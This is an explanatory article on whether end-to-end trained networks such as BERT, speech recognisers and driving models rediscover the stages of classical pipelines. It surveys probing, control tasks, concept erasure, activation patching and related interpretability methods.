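# Do end-to-end trained networks rediscover the pipeline stages they replaced?

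## What did end-to-end networks replace, and what would count as rediscovering it?

End-to-end training adjusts all the parts of a neural network together to improve one final output, without setting targets for the steps in between. Networks trained this way now transcribe speech, analyse text, find objects in images and steer cars. Earlier systems did these jobs with pipelines, chains of separately designed stages that each passed a defined output to the next. A speech recogniser had one stage for the sounds of the language and another for the likely order of words. A driving system had one for finding other vehicles and another for choosing a path.

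End-to-end networks are not explicitly trained to produce those intermediate results, but researchers have reported finding them inside trained networks. In the best-known report, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) concluded that BERT, a widely used text network from Google, represents the steps of the traditional language pipeline in roughly their traditional order. Judging such a claim requires knowing what the old stages did and being careful about what "rediscover" means.

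### Four classical pipelines

Given the sentence "Maria sold the Ford because she needed cash", a classical language system first splits the text into words. A part-of-speech tagger then gives each word its grammatical class ("Maria" is a proper noun, "sold" a past-tense verb), and a parser works out the structure: "Maria" is the subject of "sold", "the Ford" is its object, and the clause starting with "because" depends on the verb. An entity recogniser finds the names and labels each with a type, such as person for "Maria". Semantic role labelling identifies who did what to whom. Maria would get the label ARG0 (here the seller) and the Ford ARG1 (the thing sold), just as John and the apple do in "John ate the apple", an example from *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011). Coreference resolution comes last and links "she" to Maria.

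Some of this order reflected real dependencies between stages, and the rest was habit. The best semantic role labellers that Collobert and colleagues reviewed needed a parse tree, because they picked out nodes of the tree that might be arguments of the verb and then classified them, partly by the path through the tree from node to verb. Entity recognition had no fixed place. Tenney and colleagues list it after parsing, but *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) describes a pipeline that runs it before parsing and has no stage for semantic roles. So a network in which entity types appear before syntax would depart from Tenney and colleagues' order but match that of a pipeline many people used.

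The pipeline also runs in only one direction. If the entity recogniser labels "Ford" as a company, the role labeller may later identify the Ford as the thing Maria sold, but the pipeline has no way to use that to correct the earlier label.

For speech, suppose someone records the words "pass the knife". Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, divide the classical recogniser into acoustic feature extraction, an acoustic model, a language model and a search. Feature extraction turns the sound wave into a series of short lists of numbers, typically one every ten milliseconds, that describe how much energy the sound has at different frequencies. The acoustic model scores how well those numbers fit each phone, a phone being a basic speech sound. The usual tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats a sound as a passage through a few states and lets the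 sound stay in each for a longer or shorter time, so that it fits slow and fast speakers alike. Gales and Young (2007), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, placed it at the heart of virtually every recogniser of their day. A pronunciation dictionary, which people compiled separately, supplies the link from phones to words: "knife" is *n ay f*. The language model gives the probability of a word sequence before any sound comes in. The search then looks for the word sequence W that best explains the acoustic features Y:

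W* = the W that maximises P(Y | W) × P(W)

The acoustic model and the dictionary give P(Y | W), and the language model gives P(W). If noise masks the last consonant, "knife" and "night" (*n ay t*) fit the sound about equally well, and P(W) determines the choice because people say "pass the knife" more often than "pass the night".

The image pipeline started from edges. In Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs's 2005 pedestrian detector, a fixed formula records how strongly brightness changes in each of nine directions in each small patch of the picture. According to University of Washington course slides, this produces 3,780 numbers per window (15 × 7 patches × 9 directions × 4 ways of normalising against neighbouring patches), which a simple classifier weighs up. *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013) put a layer of parts between the edges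 and the final decision. Its person model has a coarse "root" template for the whole body and finer templates for regions such as the head and the right shoulder, with spring-like connections that tie each part to its usual position. A window's score is the sum of the template matches, minus a penalty for each part that is away from its usual position, plus a constant. If the score passes a threshold, the system reports a person.

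This pipeline was already partly learned. Felzenszwalb and colleagues fixed the edge features and the number of parts (eight in all their experiments), but they gave the training procedure only boxes around whole objects, and it learned the parts from those. People named one of the resulting templates "head" afterwards. "Rediscovering the parts" is therefore a looser idea in vision than "rediscovering the parts of speech" is in language, where human annotators had labeled each word with its part of speech.

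*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes a modular driving system in which a perception module detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where each object will move over the next several seconds. A planning module picks a safe and comfortable path, and a control layer turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Perception commonly passes on moving objects as three-dimensional boxes. If a ball rolls out between two parked cars, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that the perception engineers must already have put "ball" on the list of detectable objects. Otherwise, perception produces no box for the ball, and the planner has no reason to brake.

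### Training from input to output

The modular designs let engineers debug or replace one stage without touching the others, but the connections between stages caused problems. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, describe perception modules tuned for detection scores that were only weakly related to good driving, and planners working from summaries that left out much of what the sensors recorded. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds that errors compound from module to module. End-to-end training was a response to these problems that kept the input and the final output, and let training determine what passes between them.

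A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list on, so that a network with L layers is one function inside another:

f(x) = f_L( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … )

A layer's representation of an input, or of one piece of it such as a word or a slice of sound, is the list of numbers the layer computes for it. During training, a program measures the error between the network's final output and the right answer. Backpropagation then works from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that should reduce it. After many examples, the middle layers compute representations that are useful for the task, though nobody chose what those representations should mean.

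*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) describes an end-to-end speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. Its network had five hidden layers and took in a spectrogram, which records the energy of the sound at each frequency in each slice of time. For every slice, the network was trained to output a probability for each letter, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank". The training transcripts had no timing information, so the error measure added up the probabilities of every way of stretching the transcript over the slices. Prabhavalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the word "see" over ten slices. One valid path is s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank. Merging the repeats and then dropping the blanks leaves "see". Hannun and colleagues stressed that they needed no phone dictionary, "nor even the concept of a 'phoneme'".

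They kept one old stage. The network on its own wrote "bostin" for "boston" because its training recordings were too few to include every word, so they added a separate language model with statistics from 220 million phrases of text. A year later, Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015) tried doing without one in *Listen, Attend and Spell*. On a subset of Google's voice search data, their network got 14.1% of words wrong with no dictionary or language model, and 10.3% when a language model re-ranked its best guesses. The best classical hybrid got 8.0% wrong. End-to-end recognisers have since become the prominent approach, according to Prabhavalkar and colleagues, but the early results show that "end-to-end" is a matter of degree. Prabhavalkar and colleagues list eight different things that speech researchers have meant by the term.

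End-to-end speech recognisers replaced a pipeline directly. Both the old and new systems turn sound into text, so it makes sense to ask whether the new one passes through the same stages on the way. The same holds for a network that turns camera images into steering. BERT, however, was trained to restore hidden words in a 3.3-billion-word collection of English text and to judge whether one sentence follows another, which no classical pipeline was built to do. It displaced language pipelines because engineers found that they could build taggers, question-answering systems and much else on top of it. If syntax appears inside BERT, the likely reason is that syntax helps in guessing missing words. That is arguably a more interesting finding than phones inside a recogniser, but syntax is a stage that BERT "replaced" only in a weaker sense.

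### Four claims that are easy to run together

A report that a network has rediscovered a pipeline stage can make one or more of four claims: the stage's information is *decodable*, meaning an observer can read it out of the network's representations; the stages are *ordered* as in the classical design; the network *used* the stage's information to produce its output; or the stage is *separate*, with its own part of the network.

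Phones can be decodable from a network that does not follow the classical order of phones first, then words. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a twelve-layer network trained to turn recordings into letters has rebuilt the phone stage. She trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the frozen network's representations as input, and at layer 9 it identifies the current phone correctly nine times out of ten. However, a second probe can already identify the word at layer 5. The network may recognize "knife" from the overall shape of the sound. If so, the phones *n ay f* are decodable because anything that identifies the word also identifies its phones, and the classical order does not hold.

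Suppose instead that phones become readable at layer 3 and words at layer 8, which is the textbook order. The researcher removes the information her probe relied on from layer 3, and the transcripts do not change. The network evidently uses something else to recognize the words, maybe syllable-sized patterns that correlate with phones, and the phones she found were a by-product.

In a third version, the same removal ruins the output, and "knife" comes out as "night". The network uses phones, but the activations that encode them also encode the speaker's pitch and the background noise, and the phone information is spread over layers 2 to 6. An engineer could replace the pronunciation dictionary in a classical recogniser with a better one, but this network has no separate part to replace. The stage would be separate in the way the old one was only if some identifiable group of units did the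 phone work and little else.

The four claims do not strictly build on one another. For example, a network could use phones that it computes in an unclassical order. Still, evidence for decodability is by far the easiest to collect, and much of the literature stops there. Tenney and colleagues noted that finding a pattern with a probe does not show how the network uses it, and that a pattern the probe misses may still be there. On separateness, *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) assumes that end-to-end training rules out a clean break between the parts of a network that extract features and the parts that control the car. Experiments can test that assumption. The later sections grade the evidence by these four claims.

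### Stages that emerge and stages that engineers put in

A network rediscovers a stage only if nobody supplied it. Engineers supply stages in at least three ways, sometimes without meaning to.

An end-to-end network can resemble a pipeline because of its architecture. The network of Chan and colleagues has an encoder that processes the sound, an attention mechanism that selects which stretch of sound matters for the next letter, and a decoder that produces letters one at a time. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) compares these to the acoustic model, the alignment step and the language model of a classical recogniser. Finding knowledge of spelling in the decoder would not be very surprising, since it takes the previous letters as input. The architecture can also determine the order of processing. In the network of Hannun and colleagues, the first three layers take in at most nineteen slices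 of sound, about a fifth of a second, and only the fourth layer passes information along the whole recording. Such a network has to process short sounds before long words, whatever the training data contain.

Auxiliary supervision, meaning extra training targets for intermediate outputs, is a more open way of doing this and is common in driving. UniAD, an influential driving network, organises object detection, tracking, mapping and motion prediction around a final planning objective. Guan and colleagues count it as end-to-end because that objective couples its parts, which is fair on their definition. But a researcher who finds vehicles represented inside UniAD has found what its designers trained it to represent. Other networks have no such targets. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) cites one that goes straight from a camera image, a few measurements and a command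 such as "turn left" to an action. Any representation of lanes or cars inside such a network would need another explanation. Training with auxiliary targets also doesn't guarantee that the planner uses the intermediate outputs. A network can produce excellent boxes around vehicles on one branch while its planner relies entirely on other information.

The last way is to start from an already trained component. Collobert and colleagues trained a language model on about 852 million words of unlabelled text, then used the resulting representations for tagging and role labelling. Unlabelled text contains no grammatical annotations, so any grammar found in such a component still counts as emergent. It doesn't if the earlier training used the old stage's own labels. Many neural acoustic models, for example, learned from recordings in which an older hidden Markov system had already labelled each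 slice of sound with a phone. A network first trained on those labels, and later trained end to end on transcripts alone, may well contain phones, but it got them from the classical pipeline.

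## How can a processing stage be detected inside a network?

Most reports of rediscovered stages rely on probes. To test a network for parts of speech, a researcher takes sentences that linguists have already tagged and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict each word's tag from the vector (the list of numbers) that one layer computes for it. She then measures the probe's accuracy on sentences not used in training and repeats the process for the next layer.

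The simplest probe is linear. It computes one weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible tag and picks the tag with the highest sum:

tag = the t that maximises w_t · h + b_t

Here h is the representation, and training sets the weights w_t and the offsets b_t. A linear probe works only if flat boundaries separate the vectors of nouns from those of verbs. A nonlinear probe, usually a small network with one or two hidden layers, can also find curved boundaries, which helps if the network encodes a property in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. But a powerful probe may do the tagging itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves the whole input, an expressive enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from it.

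### Is the probe doing the work?

Hewitt and Liang tested for this with control tasks. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags as the real task. "Knife" might become a verb, and it then stays a verb in every sentence. Nobody could learn these tags from English text, so a probe can get them right only by working out which word it has in front of it and memorising that word's arbitrary tag. The score they proposed is a subtraction:

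selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In a test on ELMo, a text network slightly older than BERT, a linear probe on the first layer got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a gap (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A nonlinear probe got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The nonlinear probe was marginally more accurate on the real tags, but it could have reached most of its score by memorising. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, it did better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity on tags to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point.

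A probe can also be tested on a network that has learned nothing from context. Hewitt and Liang put random, untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe still got 96.3% of the tags right, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. Tagging accuracy of around 96% is therefore very weak evidence of what a layer learned in training.

Selectivity is still in common use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, presents it as the baseline check on a probe. But selectivity has its own problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting a language model. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right and had the worst selectivity in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this to the assumption that a representation cannot carry information about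 random labels. If the label depends only on the word, any representation that identifies the word carries that information.

The same problem affects *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 language models. Probes for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") were 80% to 100% accurate in early layers, but their selectivity was near zero. Li and Subramani attribute the accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But an English word's spelling nearly always determines its dictionary form, just as it determines the control label, so subtracting the control accuracy probably removes most of what they wanted to measure. Their result for inflection, such as past tense or plural, is more reliable because many words share each inflection, and selectivity stayed between 0.4 and 0.6 at all depths.

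### Information and the ease of extracting it

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, questioned whether it makes sense to ask how much syntax a representation contains. Let T be the tag, S the sentence and R the network's representation of it. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Since the network computes R from S and nothing else, the data-processing inequality applies:

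I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Processing a sentence can lose information about the tag but cannot add any. If no two inputs produce the same vectors, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from its vectors, so they hold as much information about the tag as the sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues consider that assumption mild, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. On this argument, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the input sentence. Likewise, a recording of "pass the knife" contains at least as much information about its phones as any layer of a speech recogniser.

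Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, since a better probe gives a tighter estimate of the information. They also saw no reason to penalise memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. But they acknowledged that people who prefer simple probes usually care about how easily the information can be extracted, and that researchers had hardly begun to define what that means.

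Their experiments compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. BERT carried more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, its advantage was at most 12%, in English. In several languages fastText scored higher on parts of speech, which the theory rules out. Imperfect probes and limited data caused this result, so the experiment was measuring how easily information could be extracted rather than how much the vectors contained.

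Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, found a way to put a number on it. Suppose Alice has the representations and their tags, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct tag a probability p, sending that tag costs −log₂ p bits. That is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.015 bits when p is 0.99. Without a probe, one tag out of 45 costs about 5.5 bits. In one version of the scheme, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the tags at full price. Both of them train the same probe on those tags, Alice uses it to send the next batch, and they retrain on everything sent so far. The total cost is

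L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(next batch of tags | their representations)

where t₁ is the size of the first batch, K is the number of tags, and p_i is the probe after the i-th round of training. If a layer lays out parts of speech in a simple way, the probe becomes good after a few examples and the message is short.

A nonlinear probe on ELMo's bottom layer, which holds word vectors without context, got 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on random ones. The code lengths were 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, so the random tags were much harder to learn even though the probe scored higher on them. Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probe designs. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of them, while code length did not rank them wrongly for any.

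These corrections to probe accuracy sometimes disagree. On part-of-speech tags, Hewitt and Liang found ELMo's second layer more selective than its first, 31.4 against 26.0. Voita and Titov, using the same network and data, got a shorter code for the first layer, 96 kilobits against 115. The layer that best represents parts of speech therefore depends on the score, and so does any order of stages inferred from probe scores. In BERT, the amount of context each task needs also confounds that order.

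### Properties that travel together

Random labels guard against memorising words, but not against a simpler property that accompanies the one of interest. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models recognise rhetorical parallels in Latin sermons, such as "strength might be weakened, health might be wounded". They scored each method's ranking of candidate passages from 0 to 1. Probes on Meta's Llama 3 models reached 0.93, whereas prompting the models for an answer gave 0.17 to 0.18. A baseline that used only the distance between two passages scored 0.98, because parallel phrases usually sit close together. The prompts listed the candidates in random order to remove that cue. The probes may therefore have picked up little more than closeness, so the gap between probing and prompting doesn't necessarily show that the models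 hold knowledge they cannot express.

The better recent studies identify a nuisance variable that a probe could exploit and build a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help when transplanted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gave every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat the shuffled-label control. This is much better evidence than accuracy alone, but it addresses only the confound the researchers thought of.

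Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe takes features that people understand and tries to reconstruct the network's representation from them. They fitted a regularised linear regression to features for acoustics, phones, speaker identity, syntax and vocabulary, and measured the unexplained variance, which is 0 when the reconstruction is perfect. Then they removed one group of features at a time, refitted the regression, and recorded how much the error grew:

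contribution of a feature group = error without it − error with all groups

Because a single regression uses all the feature groups to explain the same vectors, their contributions are on the same scale, unlike ordinary probe scores. In wav2vec2, a speech network pre-trained on audio without transcripts, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the current phone with 70.3%. Yet removing the phone features damaged the reconstruction more than removing the speaker features did. In a version that Shen and colleagues tuned to identify speakers, phones could still be decoded from the top layers, although they explained almost none of the variance there. The method also separates syntax from vocabulary. In BERT, grammatical features improved the reconstruction even when the regression already included word vectors.

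Shen and colleagues warn that a group's contribution depends on how many features it has and how rich they are, so rankings across groups need care. Variance is also an uncertain guide to importance, because a network could in principle base its output on a direction that accounts for a tiny share of the variance. The encoding probe is a stricter test of what a representation holds, but like every other probe, it does not show whether the network uses any of it.

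### From decodable to used

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that probes can recover information a network doesn't need for its task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and trained one set only on sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help these networks with the task, since it never varied. Probes still recovered tense from one of them with 82.79% accuracy, compared with 82.93% for the same design trained on ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%.

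Much of this came from the initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense in that design fell from about 82% to 61%, which was still above chance. These were small networks of a kind that is no longer used, but in newer networks too, a property can be decodable simply because nothing in training removed it.

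To find out whether a network uses a property, one can take the property away and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this to BERT with a form of concept erasure:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, say part of speech, from the representations.
2. Project the representations so that they lose every direction the probe relied on.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too, until no linear probe does better than always guessing the commonest tag.
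4. Pass the cleaned representations to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

Deleting directions from a network's representations does some damage whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They counted a property as used only if removing it hurt performance more than removing the random directions did. They also gave the correct tags back to the damaged network and retrained its final layer, to check that the missing tags accounted for the drop in performance.

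BERT originally predicted 94.12% of words correctly. Erasing a coarse set of 12 parts of speech from its last layer cut this to 61.92%, while random removal left it at 89.65%. Restoring the tags raised accuracy to 97.26%. Accuracy fell most on function words. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, its accuracy on determiners such as "the" and "a" dropped from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" instead of "and" and "say" instead of "of". This is good evidence that BERT uses the part-of-speech information in its last layer to predict words.

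In a study by Elazar and colleagues, a probe found the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information barely changed the network's word-prediction accuracy (94.00% before, 94.21% after). Across the six properties they studied, they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and how much removing that property hurt word prediction. Six is a small sample, but the phrase result alone shows that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode from it.

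They also concluded that BERT needs dependency labels, but the evidence is weak. Erasing the 41 labels removed 738 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7.05%, but removing dimensions at random also lowered it, to 12.31%. When the words were hidden, both kinds of removal left accuracy at 4.67%, so by their own rule that test offers no evidence that BERT uses the labels.

Erasure can also provide evidence about the order of stages when applied layer by layer. With all words visible, removing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12, although Tenney and colleagues had placed that stage early. With the target word hidden, as in BERT's own training, layer 3 was among the most sensitive. The two studies used different sizes of BERT, so this is at most a partial contradiction. The results do show that the layer where a property is easiest to read need not be the layer where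 it matters.

The method's main weakness is that it removes only what a linear probe can find. After Elazar and colleagues erased parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the information, with accuracy roughly 6 to 13 points lower. A newer method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), does less damage to other information. A linear classifier can beat constant guessing only if the average representation differs between classes, so LEACE calculates, in a single step, the smallest change that gives all classes the same average. For 12 tags this alters at most 11 directions, whereas the older method's repeated projections removed 264 from BERT's last layer. LEACE is still linear, so if noun vectors all lie close to the centre and verb vectors in a ring around it, their averages coincide and a later layer can easily tell them apart. Both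 methods also remove part of anything that correlates with the target, which matters as much in speech models, where researchers have erased candidate stages in the same way.

Changing a property can be more informative than deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changed what BERT-type networks encode about relative clauses and observed which verb they chose. In "the keys that the man lost are here", the verb "are" must agree with "keys", not with "man", which is inside the clause. If changing the encoded position of the clause shifts the verb choice in the direction grammar predicts, the network is probably using clause structure. Damaging the representation alone would be unlikely to produce such a specific error.

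Activation patching takes its replacement values from a real input. Suppose a language model has to continue "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". The researcher runs both phrases and stores the internal vectors of the first. She then runs the second again, but at one layer and one word she overwrites the vector with the stored one. If the model now prefers "are" to "is", that location carries something that controls the verb. A common way to score the effect is

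effect = (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched)

where each term is the model's preference for "are" over "is". With a preference of +3 on the plural phrase, −2 on the singular one and +2 after patching, the effect is 4/5, or 80%.

Patching provides evidence that a network uses particular information, and it can test a single neuron or a single attention head (one of the units in a layer that move information between words). It is therefore one of the few methods that can help determine whether a stage is separate. Its results depend on the pair of inputs, because a patched vector carries over everything that differs between the two phrases at that point. The experiment can show that a location matters, but identifying which property matters there requires a careful choice of pair. A null result is ambiguous, since other parts of the network may supply the same information.

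### Methods that do not start from labels

The probing and erasure experiments above needed someone to choose a category and label examples of it, so they can only test for stages a researcher already has in mind. Some other methods start from the network's outputs or activations instead.

The logit lens applies to language models. Such a model turns its last layer's vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary by multiplying it by a fixed matrix. The logit lens does the same with a vector from a middle layer:

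scores at layer l = U · norm(h_l)

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix U to norm(h_l), where h_l is the vector at layer l and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before U. After "The capital of France is", a researcher can see at which layer "Paris" becomes the top-ranked word. The method doesn't need a trained probe, which could learn the task by itself. But the model's training never required middle layers to use the coordinates of the output matrix, and the lens often gives nonsense at early layers even when they hold useful information. Training a small translator for each layer improves the readings, but again raises the question of whether the translator learned the task itself. The lens also shows only words, so it can show at which layer an answer appears but has no natural way to display a parse tree.

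Feature visualisation is mostly used on image networks. It starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make one unit respond as strongly as possible, with a penalty on unnatural images. If the result is full of curves, the unit may be a curve detector. But the image shows only what excites the unit most, and the same unit may respond less strongly to cat faces or car bonnets. Looking at real images that excite the unit to different degrees helps reveal such responses. Neither technique tests whether later layers use the unit.

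Units that respond to unrelated things are the reason for sparse autoencoders. These are second networks that re-express a representation as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W h + b), ĥ = D f + c

The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, f lists how active each dictionary item is, and D holds the direction that each item stands for. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the reconstruction ĥ close to h while keeping most of f at zero, for example by minimising

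|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ f_i

where a larger λ forces the autoencoder to use fewer items. A 768-number vector might get a dictionary of 16,000 items, of which 50 are active for any one word. The researcher then looks at the texts that activate an item and gives it a name, such as "past-tense verbs". She can also delete the item from the reconstruction and see whether the output changes, which moves the evidence from decodable towards used.

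Sparse autoencoders can find features nobody thought to look for. Their main weakness is that the dictionary of features they learn depends on choices made outside the network. A larger dictionary may split "past-tense verbs" into several narrower features, and two training runs can produce different sets. The reconstruction also omits some information that the network may use. People still name the features by reading examples, which can reintroduce a preference for familiar grammatical categories.

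## Does BERT work through language in the order of the classical pipeline?

The claim that BERT contains a pipeline was first based only on probes. Tenney and colleagues did not erase or patch anything, so their experiment can show only whether the classical stages are decodable and ordered. In their abstract, they went somewhat further and wrote of "the regions responsible for each step", which would mean the stages are also at least partly separate.

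### Eight probes on a frozen network

Tenney and colleagues used two sizes of BERT, one with 12 layers and one with 24 (BERT-large). They froze the weights, so that training the probes could not change the network. In each of their eight tasks, a probe receives the vectors for one or two spans (runs of neighbouring words) and has to predict a label. The sentence "Maria sold the Ford because she needed cash" will do for seven of the tasks:

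| Task | Span or spans | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | "sold" | past-tense verb |
| Constituents | "the Ford" | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | "sold", "the Ford" | object |
| Entities | "Maria" | person |
| Semantic roles | "sold", "the Ford" | ARG1, the thing sold |
| Coreference | "Maria", "she" | same person |
| Semantic proto-roles | "sold", "Maria" | properties such as acting on purpose |
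| Relation classification | "names", "space" in "NASA Kepler mission sends names into space" | a thing and its destination |

The probe receives only the vectors inside the spans. When it labels "Ford" as a person or a company, any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must have reached the vector for "Ford" through BERT's layers.

The information a task needs may be spread over several layers, so the probe takes a weighted average of them:

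h = γ (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

Here h_ℓ is the word's vector at layer ℓ, and γ is an overall scale. Layer 0 is the word's vector before any context has come in. The mixing weights s_ℓ are positive and add up to 1, and training sets them along with the rest of the probe. Tenney and colleagues summarised them in one number per task:

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

A high value means that the probe drew mostly on late layers.

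Their other measure, the expected layer, needs a series of probes for each task. Probe 0 may use only layer 0, probe 1 may use layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top. The gain from admitting layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = score(probe ℓ) − score(probe ℓ−1)

and the expected layer is the average layer at which gains arrive, weighted by their size:

expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

Both sums start at layer 1. Suppose a probe on a four-layer network gains 4 points from adding layer 1, 2 points from layer 2, none from layer 3 and 1 point from layer 4. The expected layer is (1×4 + 2×2 + 3×0 + 4×1) / 7, or about 1.7.

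Tenney and colleagues found that information about parts of speech appeared earliest in BERT's layers, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, and concluded that BERT had reproduced the traditional sequence. The position of entities is less clear. The paper's abstract puts them between parsing and semantic roles, the list in its results section omits them, and a later group that repeated the experiment in Dutch summarised the original finding as entities before dependency parsing.

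### Complications in the same results

A probe on layer 0 already gets 89% of the part-of-speech tags right. These tags can be predicted from the word alone. For example, "the" is a determiner wherever it occurs. The expected layer is calculated only from gains at layer 1 onwards, so it leaves these cases out. The early position of part-of-speech tagging therefore describes only a minority of cases, such as "cash", which can be a noun or a verb.

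The two measures also point to different parts of the network. In BERT-large, most of the gains come in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights peak in layers 9 to 20. Both results can hold because a probe may be able to classify most examples from early layers even if later layers contain the same information in a more convenient form. "The layer where BERT does parsing" therefore depends on whether it means where the information first becomes available or where a classifier draws on it most.

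A probe can often identify an entity's type from BERT's layer 1, presumably because a name like "Maria" almost always refers to a person. Averaging over many such easy examples makes entity recognition look like an early stage, regardless of how BERT handles the difficult ones.

Tenney and colleagues followed individual difficult sentences through the layers. One began "he smoked toronto in the playoffs with six hits", where "smoked" means "beat" and "toronto" is a team. By layer 2 or 3 the probes had correctly labelled the role of "toronto" as ARG1, the one beaten. They still labelled it a place, and this changed to an organisation only over layers 3 to 7. In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", where "china today" names an organisation, the changes came in the more traditional order. The probes changed its label from common noun to proper noun in layers 3 to 5 and from date to organisation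 in layers 4 to 5, and agent became a candidate for its role in layers 6 to 9.

A one-way pipeline that labels entities before roles cannot produce the "toronto" result. Tenney and colleagues took the example as a sign that BERT can revise low-level decisions using higher-level ones. That is plausible, but the probes show only that the role could be decoded before the type. BERT could have corrected the type using the word "playoffs" rather than the role.

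Revision of this kind would also fit the older idea of language processing better than the strict pipeline does. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, write that the pioneers of machine translation tried to carry as much ambiguity as possible from each level of analysis to the next. On their account, the rigid pipeline view came in only around 1980, and researchers almost immediately began apologising for it as a convenient abstraction.

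### Other tests of the same idea

In the same year as Tenney and colleagues, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reported that BERT has surface features at the bottom, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. They used the 12-layer BERT, one probe per layer, and ten tasks about whole sentences. The input to each probe was the vector of a special marker that BERT places before every sentence. Their scores by layer were:

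| Group | What the probe predicts | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Sentence length | 3 | 96.2% | 69.5% |
| Surface | Which word the sentence contains | 4 | 69.8% | 49.1% |
| Syntactic | Depth of the parse tree | 6 | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| Syntactic | Sequence of top-level phrases | 7 | 84.1% | 76.5% |
| Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | 9 | 87.0% | 86.4% |
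| Semantic | Singular or plural subject | 6 | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| Semantic | Singular or plural object | 7 | 82.2% | 78.7% |
| Semantic | Tense | 9 | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| Semantic | Whether two joined clauses have swapped places | 9 | 78.7% | 74.9% |
| Semantic | Whether a random word has replaced a noun or verb | 12 | 65.2% | 65.2% |

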